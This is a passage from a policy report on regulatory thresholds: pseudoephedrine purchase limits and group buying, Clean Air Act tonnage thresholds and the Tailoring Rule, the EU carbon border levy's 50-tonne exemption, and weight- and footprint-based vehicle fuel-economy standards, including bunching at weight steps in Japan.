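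The 9-gram pseudoephedrine threshold set in 2000 applied to a single sale, so a customer could come back the next day for more. The 9-gram limit set in 2005 applies to one person's purchases over a month, and it would be hard to enforce without the logbook. Nine grams is more than a month's supply for one adult at the maximum dose on the label, so few people with colds would ever reach the limit.

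Every federal change took an Act of Congress, although states could set stricter limits of their own, and five or more did.

### Buying in groups

GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) shows that methamphetamine lab incidents fell steeply to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to more than 15,000 in 2010. Police officials gave GAO two main reasons for the rebound. Users had begun making the drug in small batches that needed less pseudoephedrine at a time, a case of drift through technical change. Producers had also learned to recruit other people to buy pseudoephedrine for them, a practice called smurfing.

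Organisers recruited students, elderly people and homeless people, among others, to each buy no more than the legal amount of pseudoephedrine, often at several shops, and then pooled the purchases. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. In Tennessee, police found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy 664 grams. The state's tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have collected 648 grams in that time without breaking the limit.

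Many states responded to split purchases of pseudoephedrine as the Treasury had responded to split cash deposits, by having each customer's transactions added up. By December 2012, 17 of them shared an electronic system that checks a buyer's earlier purchases in real time and refuses a sale over the limit. In 2011 the system blocked about 435,000 sales and allowed about 15.5 million. But it adds up purchases by identity, so it cannot detect a group whose members each stay within the limit. Methamphetamine lab incidents in Kentucky, which introduced tracking in 2008, rose from 310 in 2007 to 1,758 in 2011. Police in Indiana and Tennessee found some investigations harder, because a blocked buyer never commits the offence that used to justify a search warrant.

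Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 replaced the sales limit with a prescription requirement. The law sets no maximum on what a doctor may prescribe, so doctors decide the amount case by case. Mississippi's lab seizures then fell by 50% in one study and 77% in another. Oregon's did not fall measurably, probably because few labs were left there by then.

### Whether the sales limits reduced supply

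The pseudoephedrine limits reduced the number of American methamphetamine labs but seem to have had little effect on how much of the drug people used. Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect, using the different starting dates to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The number of labs that police discovered fell by 36%, with larger declines among small and medium labs than among the largest. They estimate that production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter. They found no increase in price, no fall in purity and no significant change in drug arrests. Positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients also stayed about the same.

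The likely explanation is imports. Mexican producers already supplied much of the market, and seizures at the south-western border rose as the state laws came in. Freylejer and Orr estimate that the controls more than doubled domestic production costs, but that imports prevented 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, includes their study among the 26 quantitative studies it covers.

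The review gives a mixed record for the federal limits:

- **The 1996 Act** had no measurable benefit in its first phase. After the second phase in 1997, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 25% to 77% in three western states. They began to recover after a year but were still below their old level eight years later. The Act also tightened wholesale controls, so the 24-gram retail limit cannot take all the credit.
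- **The 2000 Act** did not reduce treatment admissions, seizures or purity. One study found that methamphetamine became purer and cheaper.
- **The 2005 Act** made no measurable difference to lab seizures in Oregon and Mississippi, which already had their own restrictions. A study of more states credited federal purchase limits with a 33% fall in seizures of small labs, on top of the effect of state laws.

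The national reduction in labs did not last. Dobkin and colleagues found no rebound in the first year after a state restricted sales, but their data end in March 2008, and lab incidents nationally doubled between 2007 and 2010. Action against large suppliers did more to reduce drug use, though its effects could also fade quickly. In 1995, after the authorities closed a company that was diverting chemicals, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California halved, then returned to near their earlier level within 18 months.

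### Why the two limits moved in opposite directions

The buprenorphine cap used patient numbers as a proxy for quality of care. Officials feared that a doctor with too many patients would supervise them badly and let tablets reach the illegal market. But the number of patients a doctor can look after varies widely. Prescribers in the focus groups for *Strategies for improving treatment retention for buprenorphine/naloxone for opioid use disorder* thought it depended on the support they had and that no uniform limit was appropriate. The pseudoephedrine limit approximated the amount one person with a cold could plausibly use, which varies much less. Lawmakers could therefore lower the limit a long way before it affected many honest customers.

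The two limits also did different kinds of harm when they were set at the wrong level. A buprenorphine cap that was too low left people with a deadly addiction without treatment, while one that was too high mainly risked more diversion of a drug that doctors were already prescribing for addiction. US overdose deaths rose 57% between 2018 and 2023, which made any barrier to treatment harder to defend, and doctors and public health groups pressed for change.

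A pseudoephedrine limit that was too high hurt people who had no part in the sale, because meth labs caught fire, contaminated homes and injured children. Tennessee took 1,625 children from homes with labs into foster care between 2007 and 2011, at a cost of about $70 million. When the limit was too low, customers had to make another trip to the pharmacy or use a different medicine. Dobkin and colleagues noted that nobody had fully measured this burden on shops and customers. Each customer lost so little that few had reason to campaign against the limit.

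Going further than the 2005 limits would have cost an organised industry more. Between 2010 and early 2013, legislators in 18 states introduced at least 69 bills to require a prescription for pseudoephedrine, but Oregon and Mississippi were still the only states with such a law. The manufacturers paid for the electronic tracking system. GAO observed that this system kept their products on sale without a prescription.

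## Tonnage thresholds in the US Clean Air Act and the EU carbon border levy

Like the federal limits on pseudoephedrine, the tonnage thresholds in the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, can be changed only by Congress. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to change them by rule in 2010, because they were about to cover millions of small buildings. The Supreme Court overturned part of that rule in 2014.

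### Why 100 and 250 tons

The Clean Air Act's thresholds decide which factories, power stations and other fixed sources of pollution count as "major". Two permit programmes depend on them. Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD), which dates from 1977, protects areas whose air already meets federal standards. Anyone building a major source there, or changing an existing one in a way that significantly increases its pollution, needs a construction permit and must install the best control technology that the permitting authority considers available for that plant. The threshold is 100 tons of a pollutant a year for listed kinds of plant, such as steelworks and large power stations, and 250 tons for all others.

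Title V, which Congress added in 1990, requires an operating permit for plants at or above 100 tons a year. The permit gathers all the air pollution rules that apply to a plant into one document.

The Clean Air Act's tonnage thresholds are in US tons of 907 kilograms and apply to a plant's potential to emit, meaning what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. Congress set them with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in mind, which only a fairly large plant can release in such quantities. A boiler burning coal that is 2% sulphur and 70% carbon by weight emits about 0.04 tons of sulphur dioxide and 2.6 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of coal. It would have to burn 6,250 tons of coal a year to emit 250 tons of sulphur dioxide, but would emit 250 tons of carbon dioxide by burning fewer than 100 tons.

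### What happened when the pollutant was carbon dioxide

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in Massachusetts v. EPA that the Act's general definition of an air pollutant includes greenhouse gases. EPA then wrote greenhouse gas standards for new cars, which were due to take effect on 2 January 2011. Under the agency's long-standing reading of the Act, a pollutant regulated under any part of it also counted towards the permit thresholds, so carbon dioxide would enter both permit programmes on that date, at 100 and 250 tons.

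This was an abrupt form of drift. The thresholds and the buildings had not changed, but regulating greenhouse gases was about to bring in boilers that nobody had thought of as industrial plant. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) estimated the effect on the mostly state and local authorities that issue the permits.

| Permit | Number before | Number at the statutory thresholds | Extra cost to permitting authorities |
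|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (per year) | About 800 | 81,598 | Over $1.5 billion a year |
| Operating (in total) | 14,700 | About 6 million | About $21 billion a year for three years |

More than two-thirds of the construction projects, and over 97% of the new operating permits, would have been for commercial or residential buildings, whose owners had never dealt with these programmes. EPA expected the average owner to spend $59,000 to get a construction permit, before paying for any equipment, and $23,200 to get an operating permit. Permitting authorities would have needed almost 10,000 more full-time staff for the construction permits alone.

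The environmental benefit would have been small. Small sources produce only a minor share of greenhouse gas emissions, and many of the new operating permits would have been "empty" because no air pollution rule applied to the buildings they covered.

The size of the increase depended heavily on whether the estimate used actual or potential emissions. Heating systems run well below capacity for most of the year, and EPA assumed that a typical home used 10% of its system's capacity and a typical commercial building 15%. A residential building that actually released 10 tons of carbon dioxide a year therefore had the potential to emit 100. State and local agencies, using actual emissions, expected ten times as many construction permits, while EPA's first estimate, using potential emissions, was more than 140 times as many.

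EPA first estimated about 41,000 construction permits a year, then doubled that figure after hearing from states and businesses. The largest correction was for "synthetic minor" sources, which are plants that could exceed 250 tons of a conventional pollutant but whose owners have accepted a legally binding limit that keeps them under. EPA had left these plants out of its count, then accepted that many of them could not stay under the threshold for carbon dioxide because there were fewer proven ways to reduce it.

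### The Tailoring Rule

In response, EPA kept the statutory thresholds for conventional pollutants and applied much higher ones to greenhouse gases. The Tailoring Rule set the higher thresholds in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that weights each gas by how strongly it warms the climate.

From January 2011 the permit programmes covered greenhouse gases only at plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants. If a construction project at one of these "anyway" sources would add at least 75,000 tons of greenhouse gases a year, the owner had to install the best available controls for those gases too. From July 2011 a plant that could emit 100,000 tons a year needed permits for its greenhouse gases alone. EPA promised not to extend the requirements to any source below 50,000 tons before 30 April 2016.

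The 100,000-ton threshold was 400 times the higher of the two statutory thresholds. EPA had compared the likely workload at thresholds from 25,000 to 100,000 tons and chosen levels that it thought permitting authorities could manage. The new thresholds therefore reflected the staff available to process permits more than the harm done by a given amount of carbon dioxide. EPA presented them as temporary and committed to consider lower thresholds by July 2012 and to study by 2015 whether simpler procedures would make smaller sources manageable.

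An agency normally has to apply a number in a statute as written, so EPA relied on three legal doctrines. It argued that a literal reading would produce absurd results that Congress could not have intended, that Congress does not mean to give agencies impossible tasks, and that an agency may carry out a large task in steps. EPA placed all three within the Chevron doctrine, under which courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

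### Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA

Industry groups and several states, led by Texas, challenged the rule. On 23 June 2014, five of the Supreme Court's nine justices rejected EPA's argument about the thresholds. According to ELR's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), they held that the Act neither requires nor allows EPA to demand either permit solely because of a plant's greenhouse gas emissions. They said the permit programmes were meant for a "relative handful" of large sources.

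The majority and EPA agreed that applying the 100- and 250-ton thresholds to greenhouse gases would be unworkable. EPA took this as a reason to raise the numbers, while Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, took it as evidence that Congress had not meant "air pollutant" to include greenhouse gases in this part of the Act. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* summarises the majority's reasoning that "any air pollutant" is too broad to take literally, and that the thresholds show where to limit it because they do not work as intended for these gases.

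Scalia also objected to the rule on constitutional grounds. He wrote that letting an agency change a clear number in a statute would deal "a severe blow to the Constitution's separation of powers" (quoted in Montgomery, Sawula and colleagues, 2014, *Supreme Court Limits USEPA's Greenhouse Gas Regulations*). Justice Stephen Breyer, for the four dissenters on this point, accepted that somebody had to read an exception into the Act, but he would have exempted small sources and kept greenhouse gases in the programmes. That would have preserved permit requirements for the largest emitters. However, a court or agency would then have had to decide where "small" ended, a kind of choice the majority reserved for Congress.

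The ruling removed the 100,000-ton threshold but left most of the policy in place. Seven justices agreed that EPA could still require the best available controls for greenhouse gases at "anyway" sources. The government had told the Court that these plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from US stationary sources. The additional plants EPA had wanted to cover produced about 3%. Large emitters of carbon dioxide usually burn a great deal of fuel, so they tend to exceed the old thresholds for other pollutants.

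The decision left the 75,000-ton threshold for "anyway" sources with a less secure basis. The Court said EPA could exempt plants that emit trivial amounts of greenhouse gases, but noted that the agency had not chosen 75,000 tons by determining what was trivial. The 100- and 250-ton thresholds for conventional pollutants did not change.

### The reporting threshold and the repeals of 2026

EPA also runs a Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, whose threshold the agency set itself and can change or remove by rule. The programme generally covers industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and suppliers of fuel and industrial gases whose products would release that much in use (J. J. Keller, *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026). About 8,200 emitters have to report (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). Filing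 an annual report is much less work than getting a construction permit and installing pollution controls, which helps to explain why a threshold about a quarter of the Tailoring Rule's was practical.

In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, Congress also used the reporting threshold to determine which companies could have to pay for methane emissions. According to EPA, the act imposed a charge on excess methane from oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes. In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution that cancelled EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and later that year Congress postponed the charge itself to 2034.

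In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 categories of source rather than raise their threshold, which would have excused smaller sites and kept the data on the largest. Some oil and gas operations would stay in the programme but would not have to report until 2034. The agency has not made a final decision, and it has twice postponed the reports on 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA justified the second delay by saying it had more than 50,000 comments to consider and its reporting software was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over this delay on 22 October. Several states are expanding their own reporting rules.

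Other federal greenhouse gas rules have gone further towards repeal. On 12 February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and with it the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles (EPA, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). In September it repealed most of its 2024 standards for power plants, effective 16 November, including every requirement for existing plants and the requirements that relied on capturing 90% of a plant's carbon dioxide. National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) reports that EPA considered such capture inadequately demonstrated and unreasonably expensive. Efficiency standards for new gas turbines remain, as do some 2015 standards for new plants, but EPA has proposed to repeal those as well and to declare that it has no authority to regulate power plants'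 greenhouse gases under that part of the Act.

These repeals also threaten the duty to install the best available controls for carbon dioxide, which survived in 2014. That duty covers pollutants that are subject to regulation under the Act, and the car standards first brought carbon dioxide into the permit programmes. If EPA completes the power plant repeal, companies will have a stronger argument that the duty no longer covers carbon dioxide.

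### From 150 euros to 50 tonnes

The European Union faced a similar excess of small cases with its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). This is a levy on the greenhouse gases released in producing imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. It is meant to stop production moving to countries where polluters pay less for carbon. Importers had to file reports from October 2023 and must pay for goods imported from January 2026 onwards.

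The original law exempted any consignment worth no more than €150, a limit legislators took from customs rules. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains why this worked badly. Before the law took effect, the Commission had expected about 20,000 importers a year, but customs records showed about 200,000. Complying would cost a small importer between €5,440 and €6,900 a year, while the median importer of less than 50 tonnes bought only about €1,600 of covered goods a year.

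A consignment's value was also a poor proxy for its emissions. Commission staff compared importers' purchases with estimates of the emissions from producing them, and found that weight predicted emissions better than price did. The exemption applied to each delivery separately, so a large importer could escape the levy on its small deliveries, while a small firm that bought everything in one delivery had to comply.

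The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) replaced the €150 exemption with one for importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of iron and steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers combined in a calendar year. This exemption does not cover electricity or hydrogen, because a few importers handle most of the trade.

### How the Commission derived 50 tonnes

The Commission began with a target, that at least 99% of the emissions embedded in imports should remain covered, and worked back to the weight that would meet it. Staff used customs records for October 2023 to September 2024. For each importer, they multiplied the tonnes of each product by that product's typical emissions per tonne and added up the results. They could then calculate the share of emissions covered at any threshold T:

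share covered at T = emissions of all importers above T tonnes / emissions of all importers

A higher T releases more importers but lowers the share covered. The staff paper gives results for thresholds from 10 to 500 tonnes, including these:

| Threshold (tonnes a year) | Importers exempted | Emissions exempted | Importers still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 0.19% | 34,000 |
| 50 | 91% | 0.73% | 18,000 |
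| 70 | 92% | 0.94% | 16,000 |
| 150 | 94.5% | 1.62% | 11,000 |
| 500 | 97% | 3.57% | 6,000 |

A 70-tonne threshold would have narrowly met the 99% target. But the regulation's formula adds a safety margin of 0.25 percentage points, raising the target to 99.25%, and rounds the resulting threshold to the nearest ten tonnes. At 50 tonnes, the share covered is 99.27%, just enough to meet the higher target.

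The change exempted an estimated 182,000 importers, or 91% of the total. The method works this well because about a tenth of importers account for more than 99% of emissions. A threshold of 10 tonnes would already have exempted about 166,000 importers. Raising the threshold from 50 to 500 tonnes would exempt only 12,000 more, but nearly five times as much pollution.

The EU levy's threshold is 50 tonnes of goods, which embody about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide on average. That is close to the Clean Air Act's threshold of 100 US tons (91 metric tons), which would have brought some 6 million American buildings into the operating permit programme. The European programme is manageable because it covers only firms that import a short list of heavy industrial materials, whereas the American threshold applied to anyone with a large enough boiler. A tonnage that works in one setting is therefore a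 poor guide to what will work in another unless lawmakers know how emissions are distributed among the people they want to regulate.

The 99% target is still a political choice. Commission staff argued that it would exempt a negligible amount of emissions while giving the greatest possible relief, but a 98% target would have been consistent with the same data and exempted several thousand more firms. Because the law states the target, anyone with the customs data can at least check whether the tonnage threshold meets it.

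### Splitting imports

An importer that exceeds 50 tonnes owes the levy on everything it imported that year, including the first 50 tonnes. A firm at 49 tonnes therefore has good reason to stop importing, or to place its next order through another company. Splitting one consignment into several no longer helps, because the threshold applies to the year's total imports. But two companies under common control could each import 49 tonnes, the same tactic that groups of pseudoephedrine buyers used.

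The regulation contains several defences against this. The Commission sends national authorities a list of importers that have passed 45 tonnes, which is 90% of the threshold. If an arrangement has no valid commercial reason and one of its main purposes is to stay under 50 tonnes, authorities must disregard it, and they treat it as a serious infringement. Once customs officers learn that an unauthorised importer has exceeded the threshold, they must block further imports until the firm obtains authorisation or the year ends. If a firm has exceeded the threshold by no more than 10%, the authorities may reduce its penalty.

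Enforcing even a simple tonnage threshold requires officials to judge case by case whether an arrangement is genuine. The Treasury's rules on deliberately split cash deposits require the same kind of judgement, but European officials already have customs records that identify the importer, and they have far fewer firms to watch. About 16,000 importers in the Commission's data fell between 10 and 50 tonnes, and only some of them would be close enough to the threshold to gain much from splitting.

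### The yearly check

By 30 April each year, the Commission must examine the previous 12 months of imports and determine whether the threshold still exempts no more than 1% of emissions. It recalculates the threshold with the same formula, and if the result differs from the current threshold by more than 15 tonnes, it must change the threshold by delegated act from the following January. The Commission had originally proposed a tolerance of 5 tonnes. Because the formula rounds to the nearest ten, the threshold changes only if the result is 30 tonnes or lower, or 70 tonnes or higher. The wider tolerance gives importers some stability, but the threshold may lag slightly behind the data.

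The Commission published its first check on 30 September 2026, five months late. According to SMM's *EU keeps CBAM de minimis threshold unchanged* (2026), the Commission examined imports from April 2025 to March 2026, found that the exempted share of emissions was below 1% and kept the threshold at 50 tonnes. The Commission did not publish the calculation. Πιτσιλλούδης's *Κάτω από το όριο του 1% οι εκπομπές που εξαιρούνται* (2026), written for the Cyprus News Agency, reports that the exempted share was 0.87%.

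The staff paper had estimated 0.73% from the 2023–24 data. If the two figures are comparable, about half of the margin below 1% is already gone. The formula aims for an exempted share of 0.75%, so recalculating the threshold probably gave a figure somewhat under 50 tonnes, but not low enough to require a change. The check is also a weak test for evasion, because three-quarters of the data predate the 50-tonne exemption, which took effect in January 2026.

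The formula can correct for changes in who imports what, but covering more goods requires new legislation. *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (Shah and Meijer, 2026) reports that negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 that, from January 2028, the levy would also cover 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium. Both institutions must still formally adopt the agreement. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*, the Commission selected products whose carbon costs were at least 5% of their total cost, whose imports made up at least 10% of the EU market, and whose production emitted at least 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

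From July 2028, the agreement also requires sellers outside the EU to surrender certificates for all distance sales of covered goods, such as online orders, whatever their value. Sellers will therefore not be able to avoid the levy by splitting a large delivery into small parcels.

Many manufacturers and traders now under the 50-tonne threshold may exceed it once these products count towards their total. Silva (2026), in *Assofermet calls on EU to raise CBAM exemption threshold to 500 mt*, reports that Assofermet, an association of Italian steel traders and processors, asked the Commission in November to raise the threshold tenfold because of the planned extension. On the 2023–24 data, a 500-tonne threshold would exempt 3.57% of emissions, more than three times the legal maximum of 1%. That figure will change when the data include the new products, but the Commission cannot exceed the maximum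 by delegated act. It can consider a higher threshold when it next reviews the levy, as the 2025 regulation asks it to do, but only Parliament and the Council could relax the 99% target.

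## Weight and sales-volume limits in vehicle emission rules

Only Congress can change the tonnages in the Clean Air Act. The first fuel-economy law, which Congress passed in 1975 after an oil embargo, gave the Department of Transportation more freedom. It covered vehicles rated at up to 6,000 pounds, and the department could extend it to vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds if standards for them were feasible and would save enough fuel. Manufacturers set this rating, called the gross vehicle weight rating, which is the most a vehicle may weigh when fully loaded.

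The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, runs the programme, known as Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE). Each manufacturer must reach one required average, in miles per gallon (mpg), across the passenger cars it makes in a model year and another across its light trucks. Individual vehicles do not have to meet either average.

### Cars, light trucks and vehicles too heavy to count

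The rules separate cars from light trucks more by function than by weight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-passenger automobile* (2014) counts a vehicle as a light truck if, for example, it has an open cargo bed or more room for cargo than for people. It also counts off-road vehicles, which must have high clearances and either four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds. The old weight limit still matters, because extra weight can move a two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicle (SUV) into the class with the easier standard.

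From model year 1996 to 2004, cars had to average 27.5 mpg but light trucks only 20.7 mpg, so a manufacturer's trucks could burn a third more fuel per mile than its cars. NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks Model Years 2008-2011* (2006) acknowledges that this "SUV loophole" encouraged manufacturers to design vehicles as trucks, for instance by raising the body and cutting away the front below the bumper. A raised body has a higher centre of gravity, which makes the vehicle more likely to roll over, and a higher front end is more likely to ride over a car's body in a crash. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, named the Ford Freestyle and Dodge Magnum as trucks that were much like cars.

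The department raised the upper limit from 6,000 to 8,500 pounds from model year 1980. Manufacturers later sold large family vehicles just above the new limit. The Ford Excursion and the Hummer H2, both rated at 8,600 pounds or more, had no fuel-economy standard at all. From model year 2011, NHTSA extended the light-truck standards to SUVs and passenger vans rated at up to 10,000 pounds. (California's rules for driverless vehicles long used almost the same line, at 10,001 pounds.)

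Large pickups and cargo vans between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds remained outside the light-truck standards. A 2007 law required separate standards for these "work trucks" and for heavier commercial vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automobile and Light Truck Fuel Economy*. In August 2026 NHTSA narrowed its view of its own powers, declaring that it may set standards for such vehicles but not separate ones for their engines, and said it would review its existing rules.

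### From one average to a curve

Under a single average standard, a manufacturer could offset its large trucks by selling more small ones. NHTSA worried that this would put more small, less stable trucks on the road alongside very large ones. Companies that sold a full range of trucks also found the standard much harder to meet than companies that sold mainly small ones, even when their trucks were efficient for their size.

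The 2006 rule replaced the single average with targets that depend on a vehicle's footprint, which is its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) multiplied by its track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). Manufacturers could choose either system for model years 2008 to 2010, and the new one became compulsory in 2011. Passenger cars also moved to footprint targets that year. The target for a light truck with a footprint of x square feet is:

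target = 1 / [1/a + (1/b − 1/a) × s], where s = e^((x − c)/d) / (1 + e^((x − c)/d))

Here a is the target for the smallest trucks and b is the target for the largest. As the footprint grows, s rises from near 0 to near 1 and the target falls from a to b. The constant c is the footprint at the midpoint of this change, and d sets how gradual the change is. For 2011, a was 30.42 mpg, b was 21.79 mpg, c was 47.74 square feet and d was 4.65.

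| Model | Footprint (square feet) | 2011 target (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Escape | 43.5 | 27.32 |
| GM Equinox | 48.2 | 25.19 |
| Honda Odyssey | 54.7 | 22.98 |
| GM Silverado Extended Cab | 65.3 | 21.93 |
| Ford F-150 Super Cab | 75.8 | 21.81 |

A manufacturer's required average depends on the mix of vehicles it sells. One that sold equal numbers of Escapes and F-150s would have to average 2 / (1/27.32 + 1/21.81), or 24.3 mpg. If it sold only Escapes, it would have to average 27.3 mpg. Selling more small trucks raises the company's actual average but also raises its required average.

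The new design also adjusts automatically when buyers switch to bigger or smaller vehicles. In the mid-1980s NHTSA had to relax several standards because fuel prices had fallen further than expected and few people wanted small, economical vehicles. With footprint targets, the requirement falls without an agency decision when buyers choose bigger vehicles. The disadvantage is that the national average can fall too. In 2007 Congress set a minimum by requiring the combined fleet of new cars and light trucks to average at least 35 mpg by 2020 (NHTSA's *Average Fuel Economy Standards Passenger Cars and Light Trucks Model Year 2011* (2009)).

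Footprint targets also reward manufacturers for making a vehicle larger. Between the Saturn Vue, at 45.2 square feet, and the Equinox, each extra square foot lowered the 2011 target by about 0.46 mpg. On a truck whose left and right wheels are five feet apart, only 2.4 inches of extra wheelbase adds a square foot. For the largest pickups, the target almost stops falling as footprint grows, so there is little to gain. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) cites a study in which Whitefoot and Skerlos combined engineering cost estimates with a model of what buyers choose and predicted that larger footprints would be a major part of manufacturers' response to tighter standards.

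### Why a step invites gaming more than a slope

NHTSA originally proposed six footprint classes, each with its own target, but dropped them because a small change in size could have greatly lowered the target for a vehicle near the edge of a class. The US Energy Information Administration's *Fuel Economy Standards for New Light Trucks* likewise notes that small changes in footprint do not bring large cuts in the target on a continuous curve.

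Japan's fuel economy standards for 2010 set targets in steps based on vehicle weight. The target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car at or just over that weight. A 1,510 kg car that travelled 12 kilometres on a litre would miss its target by 1 kilometre per litre. If the manufacturer added 10 kg, the car would beat its new target by about 1.5, although it would be no more efficient.

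If the same drop of 2.5 were spread evenly over 250 kg, adding 10 kg would lower the target by only 0.1. To close the gap of 1, the manufacturer would have to add more than 100 kg, because the extra weight would also increase the car's fuel use.

A limit that loosens gradually with weight creates a weak incentive to add weight to every car, whereas a stepped limit creates a very strong incentive to add weight to cars just below a step. A gradual limit also doesn't cause cars to cluster at a particular weight, so any distortion is harder to measure. This is partly why Ito and Sallee chose to study Japan, whose standards change in steps.

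### Bunching in Japan

Ito and Sallee used government records of every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They counted the models in each 10 kg weight group. To estimate the distribution without the steps, they fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the groups exactly at a step. They measured bunching as the number of models at a step above the number given by the curve.

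Ito and Sallee assumed that manufacturers had made these extra models heavier, moving each up by no more than one weight class. They then raised the curve below each step until the total number of models matched the actual total. The one-class limit makes their estimate of the added weight conservative, since a car that moved up two classes would have gained more.

They found bunching at almost every step. These are some of the results for ordinary cars from 2001 to 2008:

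| Step | Target below and above (km per litre) | Models at the step, compared with the number expected | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 times | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 times | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 times | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 times | 121 kg |

In 2009 the government introduced new standards with more steps at different weights, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rules caused the clustering, because buyers had no reason to start preferring exactly those weights that year.

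Overall, manufacturers had made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which the standards were meant to reduce. They also protect their own occupants but are more dangerous to everyone else. Ito and Sallee calculated the cost of this danger alone, using an estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the chance that a car is involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points, or about 0.022 points for 110 kg (242 pounds). Valuing a life at $9.3 million gives a cost of $2,026 per affected car. If a tenth of the 5 million new cars sold in Japan each year are affected, the total is about $1.0 billion a year, and each year's cars cause roughly 100 additional deaths over their lifetimes.

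Ito and Sallee acknowledge that the total is rough. The 10% is a share of models, but the calculation applies it to sales, and popular models may have bunched more or less than others. In another draft, they put the cost at $1,525 per affected car and $686 million a year.

Ito and Sallee also looked for benefits of weight-based targets. A single target for all cars would cost makers of large cars more than makers of small ones, so society would pay more than necessary for the same fuel saving. From 2009 Japan offered buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new target for its weight, or $700 for the very small "kei" cars. Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of changing weight and fuel economy by observing which models manufacturers redesigned to qualify. In their simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target when companies could not trade credits for beating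 the standard. But trading equalised costs better and did not reward extra weight. Japan has since dropped the steps in its weight-based targets, and its targets for 2030 follow a smooth curve.

### Exemptions for small manufacturers

Vehicle rules also use sales-volume thresholds. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small carmakers, as on other small firms, and a company with only a few models cannot offset an inefficient one with an efficient one. The EU sets a carbon dioxide target for each manufacturer's average emissions, based on the weight of its cars, and offers three levels of relief from these targets.

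| Cars registered in the EU per year | Treatment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | No target | Retained, with no end date |
| Fewer than 10,000 | Company may apply for its own target | Ends after 2035 |
| 10,000 to 300,000 | Company may apply for a target based on its own 2007 emissions | Ends after 2028 |

The relief for the largest eligible companies will probably end first because it allows the most pollution. A company that sells 300,000 cars a year has almost 3% of the EU market, while one that sells 10,000 has about 0.1%. The relief for companies selling fewer than 10,000 cars a year became known as the "Ferrari amendment" when Parliament voted to extend it during the debate on the EU's 2035 target.

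The EU regulation guards against companies splitting up to stay under its volume limits. Under Article 10, *Derogations for certain manufacturers* (2020), a company in a group normally qualifies for a derogation only if the whole group registers fewer than 10,000 cars or 22,000 vans. But a brand with its own factories and design centre can apply even if its parent is large, so luxury brands owned by big carmakers may qualify.

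When Britain left the EU, it kept the regulation, but the same numbers no longer made sense because 10,000 cars is about 0.5% of the much smaller British market. British lawmakers replaced the fixed numbers with a "small volume" and a "niche volume" threshold. An annex to the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) sets both thresholds separately for 2020 to 2024 and for 2025 onwards.

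American law has similar exemptions. A company that makes fewer than 10,000 passenger cars a year worldwide can ask NHTSA for its own fuel-economy standard. EPA allowed companies with US sales below 5,000 vehicles a year to apply for separate greenhouse gas standards. This option became unnecessary in February 2026, when EPA withdrew its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. California requires manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission vehicles, but until 2035 it exempts those that sell no more than 4,500 vehicles a year in the state. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution cancelling the federal permission that California needs to enforce the requirement, and the state is challenging the resolution in court.

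### The rules in 2026

In the United States, the standards still exist, but Congress reduced the fines for missing them to $0 in the budget law of July 2025. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) notes that the standards still determine whether a company is in compliance and how it earns and uses credits. A future Congress could also restore the fines.

NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) then lowered the standards, with effect from 30 November 2026 (AutoSpies, *It's Official*, 2026). National Law Review gives the expected averages for model year 2031:

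| | Previous rule (mpg) | New rule (mpg) |
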